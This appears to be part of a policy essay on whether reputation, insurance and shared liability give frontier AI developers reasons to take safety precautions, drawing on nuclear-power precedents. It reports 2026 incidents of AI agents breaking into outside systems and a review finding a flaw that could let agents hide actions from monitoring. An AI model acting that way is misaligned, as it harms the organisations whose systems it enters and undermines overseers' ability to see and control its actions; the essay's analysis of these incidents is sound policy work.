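Investors also wanted about six times as many Anthropic shares as the company offered, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic makes a $1.8 trillion debut*, which cites The Guardian. Anthropic sold the shares for $83 each, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and they closed their first day at $97.17. Technology shares had been falling for weeks, so the demand did not come from a general rise in the market.

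After Anthropic admitted that its models had broken into three organisations, its sales still rose by about a quarter in the three months from July to October 2026. Its revenue in the first half of the year was up 1,300% on a year earlier, but that growth has no bearing on the reputational penalty, because the public did not yet know of any of the intrusions.

### Did reputation work?

Optimists can point to the pauses. No court ordered them, and a company racing its rivals gives up something valuable when it stops training. A rough calculation gives an idea of how much. Anthropic's yearly revenue rate rose by $10 billion in October. If OpenAI was growing as fast, and an 11-day pause set its growth back by 11 days, the pause would cost it about

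11/31 × $10 billion = $3.5 billion

in revenue for each year that it remained behind. This probably exaggerates the cost, since OpenAI kept selling its existing models and may have caught up quickly. But even a tenth of that sum would be more than the $200 million precaution in the base example.

The delayed release is even better evidence for the optimists. OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra back because of what it found in its own tests, before the public had used the model. A developer that cared only about the next quarter's sales would have been tempted to release it anyway.

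Sceptics can reply that customers did not punish any developer. OpenAI's reported revenue and the valuation it sought both rose after the worst intrusion so far. If a developer can raise money at a higher valuation after its agents break into another company's systems, its owners may conclude that the next intrusion will cost them little too. The pauses may also have had little to do with customers. OpenAI's managers might have feared lawsuits or new laws, or worried that agents they could not contain would damage OpenAI itself.

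Outsiders also can't easily tell how much safer the pauses made the company. In a pilot review, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes when they published in October. Customers who can't check whether safety has improved may reward an announcement as much as a real improvement.

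Both sides are partly right. The pauses show that developers respond to a failure once it becomes public, but not that they take care beforehand. The sales figures show only that any penalty was smaller than the industry's growth.

### Why sales figures can hide a penalty

Fast growth may have hidden lost business at AI developers, as it may have at CrowdStrike. Suppose the intrusions cost Anthropic 5% of its sales. Without them, its revenue rate at the end of October would have been about $85 billion instead of $81 billion. The missing $4 billion is less than half of what the company added that month, so it would not stand out in the accounts. Yet if the loss were permanent and the share price reflected it in proportion, the owners would be about $93 billion poorer.

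New product launches also make the comparison harder. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Customers who disliked the news about rogue agents may have signed up anyway because the new models were better. Some may have taken the intrusions as a sign that the agents were capable.

Customers also had few safer developers to choose from. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all broken into outside systems, so a bank that left one of these developers over the intrusions would have found the same problem at the other two. The penalty might have been much larger if only one developer had failed.

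The harm was also small. The agent in Australia read statistics and file names, and Hugging Face kept operating. Customers also had reason to think that their own agents were safer than the ones under test, since OpenAI had reduced the safety restrictions in the Hugging Face test and the agent in Australia lacked the usual safeguards of its developer's public models. Jacobs reports that some security researchers blamed a badly configured test environment. A company can fix that more easily than a dangerous tendency in the model. A mild reaction to these incidents might have been entirely reasonable.

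Researchers also cannot apply the pollution study's method to these intrusions. OpenAI has no listed shares and has postponed its listing until 2027. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, almost four months after it disclosed its intrusions, so the first price already reflected whatever investors thought of them. The next incident at Anthropic will be easier to study now that its shares trade. If they fell by 1.69%, the average for allegations of pollution, shareholders would lose about $30 billion, which researchers could compare with the expected legal costs.

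A developer can also lose goodwill for restricting how its product is used. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus lists "significant reputational harm" from the dispute as a risk, which could lead customers to delay purchases or not buy at all. A developer that wants to please every powerful customer may therefore become less cautious.

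### How large the penalty would have to be

The base example shows what a reputational penalty can add to the threat of lawsuits. As in the earlier discussion of courts, suppose that the owners can lose $1 trillion and have a 30% chance of having to pay for a $2 trillion accident. If they escape damages, they lose $100 billion in business. The precaution is then worth

0.0005 × [0.3 × $1 trillion + 0.7 × $100 billion] = $185 million a year

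to them, compared with $150 million if their reputation would not suffer. Since the precaution costs $200 million, they still skip it. Reputation adds nothing when the victims win, because the damages have already taken everything the owners had.

This calculation is correct only if customers always know whom to blame, but the 30% rested on an 80% chance that victims would trace the harm to the developer. Customers can't react to harm that nobody traces. The developer therefore escapes damages but still loses business in only 50% of accidents, and with a $100 billion loss the precaution is worth $175 million. The next table shows the yearly value for different losses.

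| Business lost if the owners escape damages | Value if customers always know | Value if customers know 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | $150 million | $150 million |
| $100 billion | $185 million | $175 million |
| $200 billion | $220 million | $200 million |
| $500 billion | $325 million | $275 million |
| $1 trillion | $500 million | $400 million |

The earlier $143 billion loss threshold for taking the precaution holds if customers always know, and it rises to $200 billion if they know 80% of the time. These losses are about 8% and 11% of the market value of a company worth as much as Anthropic.

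An accident that did $2 trillion of damage could easily cost a developer that much. The public would be far angrier than it was about Hugging Face, and a government might shut the company down without waiting for a court. The small penalties of 2026 are therefore a poor guide to what would follow a catastrophe. If the owners expected to lose the whole company, the precaution would be worth at least $400 million a year to them, and concern for reputation would supply most of the incentive that the courts had failed to provide.

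Reputation is a weaker deterrent when a developer expects a government rescue, because it will then discount the threat of closure. Trout notes that a government may rescue a company or an industry if the economy or national security depends on it, and he thinks politicians increasingly see frontier AI this way. Reputation also does little to make up for limited assets. Owners with $130 billion to lose can't lose more than that, however many customers leave, so they still skip the precaution.

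### When rivals share the blame

An accident at one developer may damage every developer's reputation. Trout explains that customers can judge an industry more easily than a single company's products, so a careless firm benefits from its competitors' good reputation. A voter who reads that an AI agent has broken into a government website may want stricter rules for every AI company.

Suppose there are five developers, and a catastrophe caused by any of them costs each of the other four $100 billion in business. The developer considering the $200 million precaution values it at $185 million, because it ignores what its rivals would lose. Those rivals would lose $400 billion between them whether or not the victims won in court, so the precaution is worth another

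0.0005 × $400 billion = $200 million a year

to them. The industry as a whole would gain $385 million, almost twice the cost, and yet the developer skips the precaution. The rivals could solve the problem by paying part of the bill or by agreeing on common safety rules, but first they would need to know how careful each company was.

If customers instead moved from the careless developer to its rivals, the rivals would gain from the accident, and the developer would bear a larger loss and have more reason to prevent accidents. Reputation works best as an incentive when customers can tell companies apart, which was difficult in 2026 because several leading developers had similar incidents within months of each other.

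American nuclear power companies learned how much they depended on each other after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant, when public and regulatory backlash hurt the whole industry and slowed its growth. Trout recounts that the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging information about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners then pressed for a settlement to limit the publicity, and the two companies abruptly settled out of court. Because nuclear companies shared a reputation, they had reason both to make one another safer and to keep the public from learning what had gone wrong.

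## Insurance: nuclear power's pooled cover and Anthropic's prospectus

If an accident at an American nuclear plant does more damage than the plant's insurance covers, the owners of every other large reactor in the country have to help pay. Some scholars want a similar arrangement for frontier AI developers, because insurance can make a company pay for the risk of a disaster every year instead of only after one happens.

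### When insurance makes a company more careful

Insurance gives a company a financial reason to reduce risk if the premium depends on the company's precautions. Suppose an insurer covers the whole $2 trillion harm in the base example and charges exactly what it expects to pay out. The premium is $2 billion a year without the $200 million precaution and $1 billion with it. The developer then takes the precaution because it saves more than it costs, no matter how little the owners could lose in a disaster or how unlikely they think one is.

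In Shavell's model, a company has less incentive to take care if its premium stays the same whatever it does, an effect called moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when insurers' efforts to prevent losses avert more harm than moral hazard causes, and that it can help most where companies were too careless before they were insured.

| Insurance | Owners who can lose $130 billion | Owners who can lose $1 trillion |
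|---|---|---|
| None | Skip the precaution | Take it |
| Full cover, same premium for everyone | Skip it | Skip it |
| Full cover, $100 million discount for the precaution | Skip it | Skip it |
| Full cover, $500 million discount for the precaution | Take it | Take it |

Insurance can only improve the poorer developer's decision, but a careless insurer makes the richer developer's decision worse. The turning point is a premium discount of $200 million, a fifth of what the insurer saves when the developer takes the precaution.

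Insurers have tools besides the premium for preventing losses. They can make the customer pay part of each loss, inspect its operations, refuse to cover it until it adopts certain safety practices, or reject a claim if the customer broke the policy's terms. Some pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws. Trout notes that large companies often buy insurance they could do without because they want the insurer's help in preventing losses.

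An insurer with many customers can also gain from precautions that no single customer would pay for. A post from the Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fire. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but gets nothing for that, whereas an insurer that covers the whole street saves money on every house. Similarly, suppose safety research costs $300 million and lowers each of five AI developers' expected losses by $100 million. None of them would pay for it alone, but an insurer that covered all five would save $500 million.

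Insurers don't always behave this way. Trout cites cases where they charged too little to win customers, failed to coordinate, or encouraged policyholders to tick boxes and hide information. He expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders, where market forces are weakest. He says his employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, did not fund the research.

The size of the policy matters as much as the insurer's diligence, because a small policy mainly affects the small accidents that it can pay for. A developer with a $50 million policy would still go bankrupt after a $2 trillion accident, so the policy wouldn't make the developer's owners less afraid of one. But the insurer would have almost no reason to prevent the accident, since halving its annual chance from 0.10% to 0.05% would save the insurer only $25,000 a year.

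### The Price-Anderson Act

Private insurers faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when nobody knew how dangerous nuclear power would be. They would cover only about $60 million of liability per reactor. Companies hesitated to build plants with that little cover, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and limited liability to the combined amount. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with a charge on the industry.

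The owner of a large reactor now has to buy $500 million of liability insurance for each site from a pool of private insurers. If an accident anywhere in the country causes more harm than that, every owner owes a retrospective premium of up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year. With about 95 reactors, this second layer provides roughly $15.8 billion, which brings the total to about $16.3 billion.

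Owners owe nothing beyond that total. Congress has promised to consider further compensation if the money runs out, but has not said who would pay. The figures below apply today's limits to three accidents. The first is Three Mile Island, where insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The last is an accident about as costly as Fukushima, where the Japanese government's estimates for compensation and decontamination come to roughly $100 billion.

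| Harm to outsiders | Site's insurance pays | All reactor owners pay | Nobody has to pay | Charge per reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $71 million | $71 million | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $4.5 billion | Nothing | $47 million |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $15.8 billion | $83.7 billion | $166 million |

A company with one reactor owes the same retrospective premium whether the accident happens at its own plant or at another company's. If all 95 reactors are equally risky, 94 of every 95 dollars it expects to pay in these premiums depend on how carefully other companies run their reactors. It still has good reason to run its own plant safely, because an accident would destroy a very expensive asset.

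### What the cap is worth to reactor owners

The cap on liability is a subsidy, because owners would otherwise have to insure against larger losses or risk paying for them. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell used what private insurers charged for the first layer of cover to estimate that the subsidy was worth about $22 million a year per reactor under the rules in force since 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated $600,000.

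The first two estimates are in 1985 dollars, so adjusting for inflation would widen the gap between them and the third. The subsidy for a hundred reactors could be more than $2 billion a year or about $60 million.

Researchers can disagree so much because the value of the cap depends on how likely a very large accident is. In an accident like the $100 billion one, the cap would relieve the reactor's owner of paying for about $84 billion of the harm. If such an accident has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening at a given reactor each year, the cap is worth $840,000 a year to the owner. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the cap is worth $8.4 million a year. No reactor owner has paid for an accident of this size in the United States, so researchers have to infer the chance from smaller losses or from engineers' models.

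This calculation also overstates what the owner gains. A company worth $10 billion could not have paid $84 billion, so limited liability would have shielded its owners from most of the harm above the cap anyway.

### How reactor owners came to inspect one another

Within months of the accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It sends teams of specialists, including staff from other companies, to inspect and grade each plant roughly every two years. It also tells all its members about mistakes that any of them could repeat. A mutual insurer, owned by the companies it covers, insures the plants against damage. The insurer requires its members to belong to the institute and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

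*Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) describes how the institute could act against a company that ignored it. In 1987 the government's nuclear regulator shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute had criticised the plant's management for years, and its president then sent the owner a harsh assessment. The company's two top executives left soon afterwards. Owners of other plants could put pressure on Peach Bottom because they feared a second serious accident would close their own plants.

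American reactors ran much more reliably in the following decades. They produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, while emergency shutdowns became far less common. The improvement was not all due to the institute, because the regulator also tightened its rules and the companies learned from experience.

The timing also makes the institute weak evidence for shared liability. The companies had owed retrospective premiums since 1975, but they didn't set up the institute until an accident had frightened the public. The premium was then only $5 million per reactor, and the companies probably worried less about paying it than about the industry's reputation and stricter rules.

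Most nuclear companies were also regional monopolies at the time, so a company in Pennsylvania could teach one in California how to prevent a leak without losing customers. A frontier developer that competes with OpenAI might lose a great deal by showing OpenAI's engineers how it trains its models.

### What AI developers can buy

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the American securities regulator on 26 October, describes the company's difficulties with insurance. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes its warning that after a catastrophic AI incident any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm. The National Law Review quotes a further admission that Anthropic may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

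Companies have reason to be pessimistic in a prospectus, since investors can sue if they fail to mention a risk, but insurers describe the market in similar terms. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models for up to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". In October 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had obtained about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money for the rest.

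Many ordinary policies held by businesses that use AI neither mention AI nor exclude it, which insurers call silent cover. The broker Aon told the Journal that more than 90% of insured AI risks are covered this way. As with terrorism insurance before September 2001, the insurer may have to pay for a risk it never included in the premium. A company with such a policy has less reason to look for a safer AI agent.

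Insurers are beginning to remove this cover. Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 and is considering others for AI agents. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) says that insurers now regulate AI "by withdrawal", and cites a report in The Information that state officials had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damages.

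The count overstates the retreat. An insurer that operates in 49 states may file the same wording in each, and filing an exclusion doesn't mean using it. American International Group, for example, says it adopts Verisk's forms automatically. The Bloomberg Law article describes the use of AI exclusions so far as limited and advises companies to worry more about older exclusions, such as those for data loss, which can also apply to AI claims.

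Marsh, the largest insurance broker, objects to the exclusions. Nick Studer, who heads its broking business, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and lead to more uncertainty and disputes. Marsh plans to advise clients to leave insurers that insist on the exclusions. Its objection is unsurprising because it represents the buyers of insurance, but a vague exclusion can indeed leave a company unsure whether it is covered.

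A clear exclusion could nevertheless make AI safer. A hospital that knows it will bear the loss if an agent wipes its records has a reason to demand a warranty from the developer or to give the agent less access. Like most contract terms, though, an exclusion does little to protect people outside the contract.

### Why insurers fear many losses at once

AllMind AI's *AI is too risky to insure*, a short news summary, cites Aon as saying that insurers can absorb one $400 million loss but not thousands of losses at once. Developers have the same reason not to offer warranties against a flaw that would affect every customer at once. Insurers charge for this risk through the premium.

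Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $40 million claim. It expects to pay $400 million a year, whether or not the claims are independent. If they are independent, the chance of more than 21 claims in a year is less than one in a thousand, so a reserve of $840 million is almost always enough. If every policy has a claim in the same year, the insurer needs $40 billion.

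Investors want a return on the money the insurer holds in reserve. At 8% a year, the reserve costs $67 million if claims are independent and $3.2 billion if they arrive together. Each customer therefore pays about $467,000 in the first case and $3.6 million in the second, although its own chance of a loss is the same. An insurer may refuse to cover AI risks because few customers would pay nearly eight times the price, even if it doesn't think the risks are especially likely.

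### Unpriced risk or a young market?

The shortage of insurance may mean that nobody is charging AI developers for the risk of a catastrophe, as sceptics of the market can argue. It is also plausible, as optimists can reply, that AI insurance is new and will grow as cyber insurance did. According to the National Law Review, ordinary policies first covered cyberattacks without mentioning them, then insurers wrote exclusions, and a separate market developed. Semafor adds that cyber insurers had massive early losses in the 2010s before they raised premiums, narrowed their cover and began to use more data.

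AI shows signs of the same progress. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, co-founded by a former Anthropic employee, has backing from the Lloyd's of London market. Before covering a model, insurers often run simulations to measure how often it makes mistakes, which gives the customer something like an independent audit. Even if a policy covers far less than the possible loss, investors learn from it that an outsider has examined the risk.

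But cyber insurance has not grown to cover the worst cases. Since 2023 Lloyd's has required its insurers to exclude the most damaging cyberattacks by governments from standard cyber policies. A mature AI insurance market might similarly cover faulty agents and stolen data but not catastrophes.

In the base example, owners with $130 billion to lose value the precaution at $65 million. An insurer that knows how careful the developer is could offer a discount worth the other $135 million, but only if it covered at least $270 billion of the harm. That is 5,400 times Munich Re's limit. If the largest available policy doubled every year, it would take more than 12 years to reach that amount. Covering one developer for $270 billion would also take up more than a third of the capital of all reinsurers, which Aon estimated at about $715 billion at the end of 2024.

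A developer without insurance may still take the risk seriously, because it has to pay for accidents itself. Anthropic's owners, with well over $1 trillion at stake, have more reason to fear a $500 billion judgment than they would if an inattentive insurer had agreed to pay it. The lack of insurance matters most when the developer could not pay, when the harm is larger than any developer could pay for, or when owners underestimate the danger.

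In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability and insurance would make AI much safer, because neither did much to improve computer security. Part of the problem was that insurers had trouble learning which precautions worked, because full reports on breaches often went unwritten. In earlier research with Daniel Woods, Schwarcz and Wolff found that lawyers often discouraged investigators from writing them, since plaintiffs might get hold of them.

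AI insurers have one advantage over cyber insurers because they can test a model thousands of times. These tests reveal common mistakes but are unlikely to reveal a failure that occurs once in many years. Insurers may also be unable to test the most dangerous models. Ed Pocock, writing for the broker Gallagher, points out that Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of its hacking skills, which kept it from people reinsurers rely on to evaluate such systems.

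According to Bloomberg Law, some of the new policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model that the customer uses for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems whose workings the customer cannot explain. The first kind would probably not cover an unreleased model that breaks out of a test, and the second might not cover any frontier model. Such policies would therefore probably not have covered the intrusions of 2026.

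Insurance for executives could have a more immediate effect. Sellers reports that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus rising costs for directors' and officers' cover, which protects managers from personal liability. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that insurers might deny this cover in some cases where a company had reported a safety problem internally under the voluntary accord of September 2026. The threat of losing cover could make managers more careful even if the company's shareholders had little to lose, but it could also discourage employees from reporting problems.

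### Making rivals pay for the rest

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Benjamin Gil Friedman, 2025) proposes a way to cover catastrophes that no insurer can. The developer that caused the harm would pay as much as it could, and the other frontier AI developers would owe the rest. Each would then have a financial reason to check how careful its rivals were.

Suppose there are five developers, and an accident at one of them, A, causes $500 billion of damage. A can pay $130 billion, about as much as the $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments that Anthropic had at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The other four owe the remaining $370 billion. A regulator divides this among them in proportion to the computing power each uses, and if one can't pay its full share,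 the others cover the shortfall.

| Developer | Share of the bill | First bill | Most it can pay | Final bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 40% | $148 billion | $1.7 trillion | $155.6 billion |
| C | 30% | $111 billion | $1 trillion | $116.7 billion |
| D | 20% | $74 billion | $300 billion | $77.8 billion |
| E | 10% | $37 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |

The prospect of this bill gives the other four developers a reason to help pay for A's precautions. A precaution that costs $200 million and lowers A's yearly chance of causing the accident by 0.05 percentage points is worth $250 million a year to society. It is worth only $65 million to A's owners, so they would skip it. The other four would save $185 million a year between them, so the five developers together would gain $50 million after paying for it.

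None of the four would pay the missing $135 million alone, because even B would save only $78 million. They would need an organisation to inspect A and either share the cost or penalise A for refusing, much as the nuclear companies did through their institute.

Friedman's proposal avoids one weakness of the Price-Anderson Act. The Act's retrospective premium spreads the loss evenly, so the owner responsible for the accident owes no more of it than anyone else. Under Friedman's proposal, A loses everything it has before its rivals pay anything, so sharing the remainder does not reduce A's reason to be careful.

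The bill depends on the rivals keeping their value after the accident. A catastrophe caused by AI might lead investors to sell their shares in every AI company. If B, C, D and E lost nine-tenths of their value, they could pay at most $302 billion rather than $3.02 trillion, leaving $68 billion of the harm uncompensated. Letting them pay in instalments over ten or twenty years, as in the nuclear scheme, would help if they recovered.

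### Trout's insurance mandate

Trout prefers to require insurance in advance. He wants a narrow mandate for a few major developers, covering the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. He warns that if a broad mandate made many AI companies buy small policies for routine accidents, insurers would have little reason to study catastrophes. Ideally, the major developers would jointly own a single specialised insurer. He would bar pure captives (insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself) because moving money to a subsidiary doesn't bring in anyone with a different view of the risk.

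A single insurer for the whole industry could collect reports of near misses from every developer, pay for research that benefits them all, and refuse to lower its standards, since no rival could offer a careless developer a cheaper policy. Trout also thinks the plan works best if the law makes the developer liable without proof of fault, or makes it the only party liable, so that the insurer knows which losses it will have to cover.

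Suppose the five developers form such an insurer, and each has a 0.10% yearly chance of causing a $500 billion accident. A fair premium for each is $500 million a year, or $250 million if it has taken the precaution. The $250 million discount exceeds the $200 million cost, so a developer that cares only about profit takes the precaution.

The insurer would collect at most $2.5 billion a year, so it would need 200 years of premiums to pay for one accident. It would therefore have to bill its members after an accident, as the nuclear scheme does. The two proposals complement each other, because shared liability provides the money and each developer learns from the insurer's inspections and yearly premiums how much its own conduct adds to the expected bill.

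Weil would let investors' capital replace insurance. Trout's rule against pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they insure, would make that harder. A rich developer might reasonably object that it can already pay for a $500 billion accident, but it would then be relying on its own estimate of the risk. An insurer owned by all five developers would give its rivals a say in that estimate.

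Trout acknowledges that under any insurance mandate, insurers may be unable to price the risk or may become a powerful lobby, and lawmakers may treat the mandate as a reason not to regulate. Pricing is less of a problem for an insurer owned by its customers, because the members can collect more money later if early premiums were too low, whereas an outside insurer might go bankrupt. Members would still have to agree on which of them was riskier, and each would have an interest in blaming the others.

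### Collusion and newcomers

Developers that inspect one another could use the inspections to agree on prices or release dates. Antitrust law forbids such agreements, which would leave customers paying more for worse products. A shared insurer could instead employ its own inspectors and give members only a grade, without revealing a rival's methods or plans. This secrecy would also keep developers from learning how close a rival was to a breakthrough, since that knowledge can make a race more dangerous.

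The nuclear institute keeps its grades confidential so that plant managers will speak openly to inspectors. But if an AI insurer did the same, it could harm the public, because the five developers might know that one of them was reckless while everyone else kept using its models. The law could require the insurer to tell a regulator about such a developer.

Newcomers would find it harder to raise money. In the example, E could lose its whole $20 billion value because of an accident at another company. If each of the other four has a 0.10% chance of causing an accident each year, and E would face a similar bill each time, its investors expect to lose about 0.4% of the company's value a year, compared with less than 0.04% for B's investors. Established developers might support the scheme for this reason.

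Congress dealt with this problem in nuclear power by exempting small reactors from the retrospective premium. A small reactor contains a smaller amount of dangerous material than a large one, but a small AI developer may not be proportionately safer. A small developer also has little to lose, which makes it more likely to take risks. An alternative is to limit what a newcomer owes for its rivals' accidents while still requiring it to insure against its own.

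### Expecting a government rescue

All these schemes depend on developers believing that they will have to pay. Trout uses the term "charity hazard" for the carelessness that results when people expect the government to cover their losses. Some industry officials have already called for a federal guarantee against AI liabilities, according to Hindustan Times.

In the example of five developers, shared liability no longer leads the group to take the precaution if the other four think the chance of a taxpayer rescue is above 27%. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that taxpayers will pay their part of the bill. The precaution is then worth $92.5 million a year to them. A's owners still value it at $65 million, assuming the government would let A itself fail. The total of $157.5 million is less than the $200 million cost, so the developers as a group skip the precaution.

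A government could charge developers for its guarantee, and charge careful ones less. The fee would put a price on harms too large for private insurers. But officials would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Even after decades of experience with reactors, economists' estimates of the value of the cap on nuclear liability still differ by a factor of more than thirty. If the fee were too low, it would be another subsidy for taking risks.

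Sharing liability might even make a government rescue more likely. If only A had to pay, the government could let it go bankrupt and rely on the other four. If all five owed more than they could raise, the government would have to choose between collecting the money and keeping the country's leading AI companies in business.
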